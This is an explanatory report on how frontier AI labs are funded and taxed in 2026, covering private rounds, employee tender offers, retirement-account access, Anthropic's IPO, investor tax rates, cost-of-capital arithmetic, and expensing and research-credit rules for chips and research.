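Anthropic raised $65 billion in one private round in the second quarter of 2026, about four-fifths of what its record IPO raised that November. Investors had committed $15 billion of that earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA, so only $50 billion was new.

A round of this size can stay well below the shareholder limit, because 100 investors paying $650 million each could fund it. Large institutions and technology companies could buy private shares long before 1996. The limits matter more for a lab's employees and the many smaller investors who want a stake.

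Smaller investors often use a special purpose vehicle, a fund set up to buy shares in one company. Under SEC rules, the vehicle normally counts as one shareholder no matter how many people own it. Twenty vehicles with 100 investors each would add 2,000 backers but only 20 shareholders. The SEC can count the people behind a vehicle if its main purpose is to evade the shareholder limit.

A lab may not want this money. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it would not recognise unauthorised transfers of its shares, including through such vehicles, so buyers could end up owning nothing of value. Organisers may also charge fees at each layer when one vehicle buys into another. A vehicle that buys existing shares pays the seller, so the lab gets no money for research.

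Employees can also sell their shares before a company lists. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for investors to buy a limited number of shares from staff at a set price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

Such sales remove one of the main reasons to list, since employees no longer have to wait for an IPO to buy a house or pay tax on their shares. They may help a lab keep researchers who would otherwise leave for a company that pays more cash. But they give researchers enough money to retire or start a competitor, so they could either help or hurt research.

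### What the public and investors lose or gain

A private lab decides who sees its accounts, while a listed company's accounts are open to anyone, including competitors. Google told prospective shareholders in 2004 that keeping information private had helped it against competitors.

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October 2026 included financial results and risk warnings that a private lab can leave unpublished, because Form D does not require them. Anthropic disclosed an $80.7 billion loss, much of it from a one-off charge, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It also warned that its AI agents could create legal liabilities for customers and that human reviewers might not be able to keep up with the agents. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) highlighted the company's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

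Staying private may also reduce the pressure for quick profits. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities. They attributed this to managers' concern about the current share price. However, most private companies have far less outside funding than a frontier lab. Anthropic's valuation before new money rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months, and investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth whether or not the company is listed.

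Ordinary savers missed most of that year's gain. By the time of the IPO, which priced Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, it had already gone to people and institutions that could buy privately. This is a strong argument that excluding ordinary savers is unfair, but their exclusion affects the pace of AI only if they would have supplied money that the labs could not get elsewhere.

### Retail funds and retirement accounts

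Ordinary savers can already own some private AI shares through funds. A mutual fund may hold up to 15% of its assets in investments it can't sell quickly. Other funds can hold more because they limit when investors may withdraw. The ARK Venture Fund, which is open to non-accredited investors, has held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

Demand for such funds does not necessarily raise money for AI companies. Destiny Tech100, a fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, listed its shares in March 2024. Within weeks they were trading at many times the value of the holdings behind them. Buyers paid that premium to earlier owners of the fund's shares, not to SpaceX or OpenAI.

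Retirement accounts are a much larger pool of savings. On 7 August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Labor to reconsider its guidance on private assets in 401(k) plans, the main type of workplace retirement account. Five days later the department withdrew a 2021 statement that had discouraged most plans from offering private equity. In 2026 it proposed the rule on prudence mentioned earlier.

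The law did not forbid 401(k) plans from holding private assets before these changes. In 2020 the department said the plans could offer diversified funds with some private equity. Employers have been cautious partly because workers can sue over high fees or poor investments. Workers also expect to move their savings at short notice, which is difficult if a fund holds shares that are not traded daily.

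If 401(k) accounts hold roughly $10 trillion, shifting 1% into private assets would supply $100 billion, but private asset funds also buy mature companies, make loans and own property. The table compares three possibilities with venture fundraising by American AI companies, which raised $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $712 billion a year at that pace.

| Assumption | New money for AI start-ups | Share of AI fundraising at the 2026 pace |
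|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to AI start-ups in one year | $100 billion | 14% |
| All of it goes to AI start-ups over five years | $20 billion a year | 2.8% |
| A tenth goes to venture capital over five years, and 86% of that to AI | $1.7 billion a year | 0.2% |

The last row is the most realistic, since AI's share of venture investment in that half-year was 86%. Even that row may overstate the effect, because some of the money would replace other investors' money. By contrast, the 1979 pension ruling opened a huge pool of savings to an industry that was raising less than half a billion dollars a year.

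The new money could matter more to smaller companies, because deals under $100 million drew only $51.4 billion in total in the first half of 2026. Savers also owe no capital gains tax on investments inside a 401(k), so a shift towards these accounts would exempt slightly more of the gains on AI investments from that tax.

### The move to public markets in 2026

SpaceX listed in June 2026, a few months after merging with the frontier lab xAI. Its IPO raised $75 billion, which rose to $85.7 billion after the underwriting banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

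Anthropic submitted its paperwork confidentially before filing publicly in October. BNN Bloomberg's *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported that some potential investors doubted in early November that the company could keep to its timetable. On 10 November Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. About 97% were new shares, whose proceeds go to the company, and existing shareholders were selling the rest.

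Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. It set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

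OpenAI had also filed confidentially by July and plans to list in 2027. Sam Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

The SEC has proposed changes to make listing more attractive. Companies could choose to report every six months instead of every quarter, and all but the largest would face lighter disclosure rules. The SEC would also expand shelf registration, which lets a company file once and then sell shares in stages when it needs money.

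PitchBook-NVCA doubts that these changes alone would persuade the most sought-after start-ups to list. They could matter more to a lab that has already listed. A newly listed company generally has to report for a year before it can use shelf registration, so a shorter wait would help a lab raise money for compute quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI are too large to benefit much from the lighter disclosure rules.

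### Whether listing speeds a lab up

A listed company can raise money from almost anyone, including index funds that buy its shares automatically. If the extra demand raises the share price, the company gives up less ownership for each dollar. Anthropic sold about 6.7% of itself for $65 billion in its private round and about 5.4% for $81.3 billion in its IPO. But its business also grew in the months between, which could explain the better terms.

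Listing also has costs. Investors who bought at $83 had gained about $14 billion by the end of the first day. Anthropic might have raised some of that money by charging more, although a higher price could have deterred buyers. The 17% rise matched the average first-day gain for American IPOs from 2001 to 2020. Private money is still cheaper for some companies, since PitchBook-NVCA found that several recent listings had priced below the company's last private round.

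Companies tend to spend more on research after listing. Woojin Kim and Michael Weisbach (2008) found that research spending rose by 78 cents over four years for each dollar a company raised in its IPO. But Anthropic could probably have raised some of its $81 billion privately, so only part of the extra research would be due to the listing. Companies also tend to list when they already plan to expand.

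Shai Bernstein (2015) tried to separate the effect of listing from those plans. He compared companies that completed an IPO with others that filed for one but withdrew, often because the stock market fell soon after they filed. A market fall has little to do with a particular company's research, so it sorts companies somewhat at random. The companies that listed produced patents that drew about 40% fewer citations, lost more of their best inventors, and bought more technology from outside.

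Frontier labs could face the same problem. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). If senior researchers leave, a lab's work may slow even though it has more money. The effect on AI as a whole may be smaller, because many of those researchers would join or start other labs. Employees who have already sold shares in private tender offers also have less reason to leave after a listing.

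Shareholder lawsuits are another possible restraint. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a misleading registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a lab promised careful safety testing, skipped it and then had an accident that cut its share price, investors would have grounds to sue.

These suits penalise misleading statements rather than dangerous research. Disclosing risks gives a lab a better defence, so a lab's easiest way to reduce its legal risk may be to write longer warnings. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up listings by companies that require shareholders to settle disputes through arbitration, a change that could make group lawsuits rarer.

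Listing also ties a lab's funding more closely to stock market prices. American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic began trading, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had warned that its IPO could bring volatility into the financial system. If a lab's share price halves, it must sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Private funding can also shrink, as it did when American venture investment fell from $358.6 billion in 2021 to $166.2 billion in 2023. A listed lab can at least keep selling shares at a lower price.

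As long as investors are eager for AI shares, listing probably speeds labs up more than disclosure and lawsuits slow them down. A government that wanted slower development would therefore gain little by forcing labs out of private markets. If Congress restored the 500-shareholder limit, the largest labs could list, and the public would learn more about them. Smaller AI companies not ready to list would find it harder to comply, and some might sell to a large technology company, as DeepMind sold to Google in 2014.

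## Who pays for frontier AI and which taxes reach them

Capital gains tax on individuals applies to only a small part of the money invested in the largest AI labs. Wealthy individuals funded OpenAI and Anthropic in their early years, but technology companies, large investment funds and foreign governments have probably supplied most of the capital since. Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's running costs. A higher rate could affect smaller AI companies more because they have fewer investors to choose from.

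### From donors to technology companies

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and others pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations. Donors don't expect a profit, so the deduction for charitable gifts mattered more to them than the capital gains rate. At the top income tax rate of the time, 39.6%, a deductible gift of $1 million could cost the donor as little as $604,000.

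By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would not pay for the compute they wanted. They set up a partnership controlled by the non-profit and let investors earn a capped profit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would keep anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and the profit cap ended. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The change also made OpenAI simpler for some investors to own. A pension fund or foreign investor can owe US tax on its share of an operating partnership's business income, but generally owes none on a gain from ordinary shares.

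Anthropic moved from individual to corporate investors faster. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped create Skype, led its $124 million round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake for about $1.3 billion, none of which went to Anthropic. The largest buyer belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund.

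Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google about $3 billion by early 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

The rounds of 2026 were far larger. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Amazon pledged $50 billion of it, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank pledged $30 billion each. Taxed individuals could have supplied at most the remaining $12 billion, about a tenth of the round.

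The sources of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May are less clear. Huxiu reports that Google led a $10 billion part and Amazon a $5 billion part. Together these are probably the $15 billion that investors had committed earlier, since the totals match. The other $50 billion came from other investors, most likely large funds with both taxed and tax-exempt backers.

### What the venture figures count

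American companies raised $320 billion in venture deals in 2025, and about 65% of it went to AI, according to NVCA (2026). About eight deals, or 0.05% of the total, made up half of the year's deal value, according to the *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

Venture deals totaled $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, with 86% of the money going to AI. Five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). American venture firms raised $72.4 billion in new funds in the first half, which would have covered less than 18% of the deals even if they had spent all of it. Their true share may be higher because they were also spending money raised in earlier years.

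Other investors must have paid for much of the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each type contributed. PitchBook and NVCA found that nontraditional investors, meaning backers other than venture funds, joined deals worth $379.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Corporate investors joined deals worth $330.1 billion, or 82.6% of the total value of deals with known investors.

These figures count the whole value of a deal, not each investor's share. If a technology company puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, the corporate total rises by the full $10 billion. If a sovereign wealth fund joins the same round, another $10 billion is added to the total for crossover investors, which include asset managers, hedge funds and state funds. Crossover investors joined deals worth $325.1 billion in the half-year. Adding that to the corporate figure gives $655.2 billion, far more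 than the value of all American venture deals.

PitchBook's figure of 87.9% for corporate investors in AI deals measures their participation, not how much of the money they supplied. Huxiu cites it to conclude that corporations are the biggest funders. That may well be true, but the figure would be the same if a corporation had supplied only 5% of every large round.

Nontraditional money is also much scarcer outside the biggest rounds. Nontraditional investors joined 16.7% of the earliest rounds, compared with 51.2% of rounds for the most mature start-ups, so a company like Tern depends more on angels and venture funds than OpenAI does. Corporate investors joined 21.1% of deals, the lowest share in a decade, and PitchBook and NVCA suggest that many companies are keeping their cash to pay their own AI bills. The number of deals with a crossover investor fell to its lowest level since 2019.

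No round in the third quarter was on the scale of the spring's, and investment fell to $98.4 billion. That brought the year's total to $515.8 billion, 82.7% of it for AI (NVCA (2026)). Those totals imply that AI's share was about 69% in the third quarter alone. Worldwide, it was almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

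Venture firms had raised $108.5 billion by the end of September, including about $36 billion in the third quarter. The third-quarter amount equaled 37% of that quarter's deal value, twice the proportion in the first half. When the frontier labs aren't raising money, venture funds and the taxes on their partners and managers matter more.

### The tax on each type of investor

An American who buys a lab's shares directly owes up to 23.8% of her gain in federal tax when she sells. She generally owes nothing on shares she gives to charity. Foreign individuals usually owe no US tax on such a gain, though their own countries may tax it. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is Estonian, so a change in the US capital gains rate would probably not have affected his return.

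Venture fund managers owe up to 23.8% on their carried interest, including the 3.8% net investment income tax, if the fund held the investment for more than three years. This condition affected few managers when exits were slow, but it may now affect those whose funds bought into AI labs late. A fund that invested in Anthropic in February 2026 could own listed shares by November. If it sold them before February 2029, its managers could owe up to 40.8% on their share of the profit. The higher rate gives them a reason to delay the sale, but Anthropic would already have the fund's money.

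Pension funds and most endowments are tax-exempt, but the July 2025 tax law raised the excise tax on net investment income from 1.4% to 8% for private universities with more than $2 million of endowment per student. These universities have long been important backers of venture funds, so the increase affects AI investment more directly than its size suggests. The new rate is still only a third of the individual rate.

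Some governments invest in AI labs through their sovereign wealth funds. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. Section 892 of the tax code exempts foreign governments from American tax on income from shares, bonds and other securities. It does not cover income from commercial activities or from businesses that the government controls, but a fund with a small stake in a lab would qualify for the exemption.

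Repealing Section 892 would have little effect on frontier labs, because the United States rarely taxes foreign investors' gains on American shares. The exemption mainly saves state funds the tax on dividends, normally 30% for foreigners, and frontier labs don't pay dividends. The exemption is worth more to state funds that invest in data centres, because foreign investors can owe tax on gains from companies that mostly own American land and buildings. To tax a state fund's profit on OpenAI shares, Congress would have to both repeal Section 892 and change the general rule for foreign investors.

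The same general rule applies to foreign companies such as SoftBank. They may owe tax at home, but Congress doesn't set that rate.

American technology companies pay the 21% corporate rate on their gains, so a change in the individual rate does not affect them directly. They can also hold a stake for decades if they don't need the cash.

### Investors that sell to the labs

A technology company that invests in a lab may get much of its money back as sales. Suppose a chip-maker puts $10 billion into a lab, which spends it all on the company's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chip-maker earns $7 billion before tax and also owns $10 billion of shares. The deal would lose money only if the shares fell by more than 70%.

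The chip-maker can therefore accept a much lower return on the shares than an investor who sells nothing to the lab. Capital gains tax has little effect on the decision. But the calculation assumes that neither the lab nor anyone else would have bought the chips without the investment. If chips are scarce, the chip-maker could have sold them to another customer and kept its $10 billion.

Nvidia made more than $40 billion of AI equity investments in the first four months of 2026, according to Huxiu. Huxiu also says that cloud companies invest in labs to secure long contracts with them. Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic fits this description, because Anthropic promised to spend six times as much on Microsoft's cloud as Microsoft promised to invest.

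These arrangements make a lab's funding look more flexible than it is, since the lab can't easily spend the money on salaries or move to a cheaper supplier, but they do pay for the compute its research needs. They also make suppliers more vulnerable, because a supplier would lose both an investment and a customer if a lab failed. The suppliers' own spending on data centres is a separate and larger source of compute, and it depends on company taxes.

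### When a higher tax raises a lab's cost of capital

Suppose an investor wants to earn 15% a year after tax, and she expects to sell a lab's shares after five years. If *a* is the after-tax return she wants, *t* is the tax rate and *n* is the number of years, the pre-tax return *r* that she needs is given by:

*(1 + r)ⁿ = 1 + [(1 + a)ⁿ − 1] / (1 − t)*

Suppose a taxable investor wants to earn 15% a year after tax over five years, which would turn $100 into $201. If she pays 23.8% tax on her gain when she sells, her shares must grow to $233, or by 18.4% a year. If Congress taxed long-term gains at 40.8%, the top rate on ordinary investment income, her shares would have to grow to $271, or by about 22% a year. A tax-exempt investor needs growth of only 15% a year in either case.

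| Investor | Current US tax on the gain | Return needed now | Return needed if the individual rate were 40.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 23.8% | 18.4% | about 22% |
| American technology company | 21% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Richest university endowments | 8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Pension fund | none | 15% | 15% |
| Sovereign wealth fund | none | 15% | 15% |

When investors require a higher return, a lab has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Suppose all investors expect a lab to be worth $1 trillion in five years, and the lab sells no more shares before then. A tax-exempt investor putting in $10 billion today would want 2.0% of the lab. A taxed individual would want 2.3% at the current tax rate and 2.7% at the higher one.

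The lab has to meet the individual's terms only if it can't raise enough money from others on better terms. Suppose it needs $50 billion and tax-exempt investors will supply all of it for a 15% return, so the lab sells shares at the price they offer. Individuals buying at that price would earn only 12.1% a year after tax, or 9.8% if the rate rose to 40.8%. If individuals dropped out, the lab would still raise $50 billion at the same cost.

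Now suppose exempt investors have only $40 billion to invest, and the lab has to raise the last $10 billion from individuals who require an 18.4% return. If the lab sells all the shares at one price, the exempt investors get 18.4% too. A tax increase would then raise the cost of the whole $50 billion to about 22%, even though taxed individuals supplied only a fifth of it.

In practice the increase would probably be smaller. Tax-exempt investors usually invest more when the return rises, so a 16% return might bring in the missing $10 billion. Technology companies would also invest at about 18%, before the cost reached 22%. A lab can also offer investors different terms. PitchBook and NVCA note that the headline valuation is usually based on the highest price in a round, which not every investor paid.

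The largest labs seem closer to the first case, since three companies pledged 90% of OpenAI's $122 billion. But their supply of capital has limits. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

That was an 11% fall in its share price. If taxed individuals set the price, raising their rate to 40.8% would lower what they were willing to pay by about 14%. So even where the tax matters most, it would lower the price by about as much as one market downturn, though a tax can last for decades, while the market may recover.

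Taxed individuals aren't the main owners of publicly listed companies either. Steven Rosenthal and Lydia Austin estimated that taxable accounts held about 24% of American corporate shares in 2015, down from more than 80% in 1965. Retirement accounts and foreign investors hold most of the rest.

A smaller AI company is more likely to depend on taxable investors. It may have two or three interested investors, and a sovereign wealth fund is unlikely to replace an angel who drops out of a $3 million round. A higher capital gains rate could therefore raise the cost of capital for start-ups that build on frontier models while leaving it almost unchanged for the labs that train them.

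### Founders and employees

Taxes on founders could still affect whether a lab exists. For example, a senior researcher who earns $5 million a year at a large technology company would keep about $15.8 million over five years after income tax at 37%. If she founded a lab instead, she would pay herself $200,000 a year, and her shares would end up worth either $1 billion or nothing.

If she cares only about her average payoff, she does better by founding the lab when its chance of success is above 2.0%, or above 2.6% if the capital gains rate is 40.8%. The higher rate changes her decision only if she thinks the chance is between those figures. If success would make her shares worth $100 million, the thresholds are 20% and 26%, and more potential founders would put their chances in that range. Like the QSBS exemption, the general rate therefore matters most to founders who expect moderate success.

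Most people dislike risk, which raises all of these thresholds. Founders may also leave their employers for reasons other than money. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and about safety, and a different capital gains rate would probably not have kept them there.

The labs' locations provide a rough test of how much taxes influence where founders start companies. A founder in California can owe about 37% in combined federal and state tax, compared with 23.8% in Texas. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab all started in San Francisco. Bay Area companies have raised $492 billion since the start of 2025, about two thirds of all American venture investment (PitchBook and NVCA). Being near other researchers and investors evidently matters more to these founders than 13 percentage points of tax. This doesn't show how many people would found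 labs if every state had the higher rate, because then they couldn't avoid it by moving.

Employees are less exposed to capital gains tax than founders. Large private companies often pay staff in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once an employee meets certain conditions. The shares' value counts as wages when the employee receives them, and only later growth counts as a capital gain. If she receives shares worth $1 million and sells them for $1.5 million two years later, she owes income tax on the $1 million and capital gains tax on the $500,000. A change in the top income tax rate would therefore affect her more than an equal change in the capital gains rate.

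Some employees also give shares away. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026 for a programme that matches staff donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Employees who expect to donate most of their shares have less reason to care about the tax on selling them.

### Revenue, debt and future commitments

A lab with enough revenue can pay for research without new investors. Anthropic is approaching that point in its day-to-day operations. The table shows its 2026 results, taken from the filing it made on 2 November, before it listed.

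| | Third quarter | First nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $9.9 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion | $104 billion |

Anthropic's revenue covered 96% of its operating expenses over the nine months. Its net loss came mainly from a $94 billion accounting charge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. When its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable to the lenders, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

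Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan reports that the company blamed its later loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. How much Anthropic can spend on research therefore depends on competition and the price of compute as well as on its investors.

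Anthropic's future bills are much larger. By 30 September it had committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045 (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026)). About $213.8 billion of this is uncertain, 吕 reports, because it is in agreements that Anthropic can still end or that depend on conditions such as a partner obtaining finance.

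Anthropic could meet the first year's payments from the $146.6 billion it had available in September, including an unused credit line. The following years look harder, because it is due to pay about $378 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year. In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure costs were 58% of revenue. To pay $116 billion a year at that ratio, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, roughly three times its recent pace.

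If revenue grows that fast, Anthropic may need little from new shareholders, and taxes on them will matter even less. If growth slows, it will have to sell more shares, borrow more or buy less compute, and its cost of capital will matter more. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic would be worth $1.27 trillion instead of $1.42 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion before 2031 and revenue did not keep up.

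OpenAI faces similar pressure. It was aiming for annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026). PitchBook valued the company at about $1 trillion, well below the $1.43 trillion valuation it was then seeking from investors, and thought OpenAI had to reach the revenue target to close the gap.

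Debt is another way to raise money without selling shares. Venture-backed American companies borrowed $64.7 billion in the first half of 2026, although $20 billion of that refinanced older SpaceX debt. The total came from only 280 loans, so most start-ups could not rely on this source. Lenders earn interest, which the tax code treats as ordinary income for individuals, so cutting the capital gains rate would not make loans cheaper.

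The labs also depend on other companies' debt. Anthropic warned in its filing that some of its partners use outside financing to build computing capacity. If lenders charged those partners more, Anthropic's compute could become more expensive or arrive late, even if Anthropic had plenty of cash.

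## How company tax rules subsidise AI research and data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $515 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026. All American start-ups raised about the same amount from investors over those months, and venture firms raised only $108.5 billion for new funds. The four companies fund their spending mostly from their own profits and borrowing, so investor taxes and securities law have little effect on it, and the rules on when a company can deduct its costs matter more.

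These rules apply to much of the spending on AI but change its cost only slightly. Immediate deduction makes AI chips about 3% cheaper to use, whereas the four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

The comparison with venture funding counts some money twice, because technology companies supply part of that funding and labs spend much of it renting those companies' computers. Some of the capital spending is also unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, and the rest includes warehouses.

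### When companies deduct chips and research

A company deducts wages and electricity from its taxable profit in the year it pays for them, but it normally spreads the deduction for a longer-lasting asset over several years. For chips and servers, it follows a five-year schedule, deducting 20% of the cost in the first year, 32% in the second and the rest over the next four. The schedule covers six tax years because it treats the purchase as happening halfway through the first.

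The 2017 tax law let companies deduct the whole cost of equipment immediately. The share they could deduct in the first year fell by 20 percentage points a year from 2023, to 40% in 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January that year (IRS (2026)). Servers and networking and cooling equipment qualify, Quartz reports, unless they are used mainly abroad. Companies still deduct the cost of a data centre's building over 39 years. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure was for servers and networking equipment, and the rest was for data centres.

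For decades companies could deduct research costs immediately, but from 2022 the 2017 law made them spread the deductions over five years for domestic research and 15 years for foreign research. Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) write in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that the law's drafters wanted revenue to offset its tax cuts and probably never meant the change to last.

The July 2025 law that expanded the QSBS exemption also let companies once again deduct domestic research costs immediately, starting in 2025. They must still spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025) treats software development as research, so the immediate deduction covers much of what an AI lab pays its engineers.

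### The value of deducting costs sooner

Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of chips. At a 21% tax rate, its deductions eventually save $210 million whichever schedule it uses. It saves all $210 million in the first year if it deducts the full price immediately, which is called expensing, but only $42 million that year, and the rest later, if it uses the five-year schedule.

Let *t* be the tax rate and *z* the present value of the deductions that a slower schedule allows on each dollar of cost. Expensing deducts the full dollar immediately, so its advantage is *t*(1 − *z*) per dollar. At an 8% discount rate, *z* is 0.876 for the five-year schedule. With a 21% tax rate, the advantage is 0.21 × 0.124, or 2.6% of the cost, which is $26 million on $1 billion.

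The advantage is larger for research, about $36 million, because the schedule it replaces is slower. Under that schedule a company deducted only 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth. Both values depend on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Gain on $1 billion of chips | Gain on $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $14 million | $19 million |
| 8% | $26 million | $36 million |
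| 12% | $36 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $43 million | $59 million |

A company with plenty of cash might use a rate near the bottom of this range because it could borrow cheaply, while a company that struggles to raise money would value early savings more.

The table overstates what the 2025 law changed. Without the law, companies could still have deducted 20% of the cost of equipment immediately in 2026, so the gain that year is about $21 million per $1 billion of chips.

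The gain on research is also smaller for companies that claim the research tax credit. Before 2022, they had to subtract the credit from their deduction. The 2017 law appears to have dropped that requirement, perhaps by accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How the “Tax Cuts and Jobs Act” Changed Cost Recovery* (2024). The 2025 law restored it, which roughly halves the net gain at an 8% discount rate, from $36 million to $18 million. At a rate of about 3.5%, these companies were better off under the five-year schedule.

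Expensing affects cash much more than value. Our chip buyer pays $168 million less tax in the first year, then more in later years because it has no deductions left on those chips. If it buys more chips every year, the new deductions exceed the ones it has used up, and it can keep postponing the tax. Wamhoff and Gardner compare this to an interest-free loan from the government.

Borrowing adds to the subsidy, because a company can expense an asset and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it. The 2025 law raised the cap on interest deductions from 30% of earnings after depreciation to 30% of earnings before depreciation. A data centre owner with $10 billion of earnings before depreciation and $7 billion of depreciation can now deduct up to $3 billion of interest, instead of $900 million.

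### Labs without taxable profits

A lab that owes no tax gets no immediate benefit from a deduction. The deduction adds to its losses, which it can carry forward indefinitely, without interest, to offset up to 80% of its taxable income in any later year.

Suppose a lab buys $1 billion of chips and first owes tax three years later. On the five-year schedule it would have built up deductions for 71% of the cost by then, so expensing brings forward only the remaining 29%, and by at most two years. Expensing is worth about $3 million to this lab today, compared with $26 million for a profitable company. If the lab owed no tax for six years, expensing would be worth nothing. Expensing could even do slight harm, because the 80% limit applies to past losses but not to the current year's deductions. The lab can avoid this harm by declining the first-year deduction.

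The research rule is different because the old version could tax a company that made no profit. If Tern earned $6 million of revenue and spent it all on engineers, it could deduct only $600,000 in the first year under the five-year rule. It would then owe 21% of the remaining $5.4 million, or about $1.1 million, unless it had earlier losses to use. Restoring the immediate deduction removed that bill.

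It probably helped some large labs in the same way. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating expenses, so if much of that spending counted as research, the old rule would have given it a large taxable profit even though it was losing money.

A lab can also benefit when it rents chips from a profitable cloud company, which owns them and takes the deduction. The cloud company pays tax on the rent it receives, so a $26 million tax saving would let it charge about $33 million less over the life of the chips and be no worse off.

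Competition should push rents down in this way when there is spare capacity, but there was little in 2026. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, and Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term computing contracts. When customers bid for scarce chips, the owner can keep the tax saving. Labs then benefit only later, if the saving leads cloud companies to build more.

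### The research credit and rented computers

The research credit comes directly off a company's tax bill. Its headline rates are 20% and 14%, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) estimates that its conditions reduce the average credit to 8.2% of each extra dollar spent on research. At that rate, a profitable company would get $82 million on $1 billion of qualifying research, or about $65 million after reducing its research deduction by the amount of the credit. That is more than twice what it gains by expensing $1 billion of chips.

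Companies can claim the research credit on researchers' wages, but generally not on equipment they buy. The U.S. Code (2018) also lets them count payments for the right to use computers in research, so a lab that rents chips could claim the credit on its rent while the cloud company deducts the cost of the chips immediately.

Treasury regulations make this harder by requiring that the computer belong to someone else, be located off the lab's premises and not have the lab as its "primary user". Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* explains that these conditions don't fit cloud computing well, because a lab often rents computing power rather than one identifiable machine. The Tax Adviser (2026) asks whether the "computer" is now the user's own device, the physical server or the whole system that processes a request.

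The answer could be worth a lot of money. Amazon has built a cluster of nearly half a million chips that Anthropic uses to develop its models. If the whole cluster counts as one computer, Anthropic may well be its primary user and so unable to claim the credit on the rent it pays.

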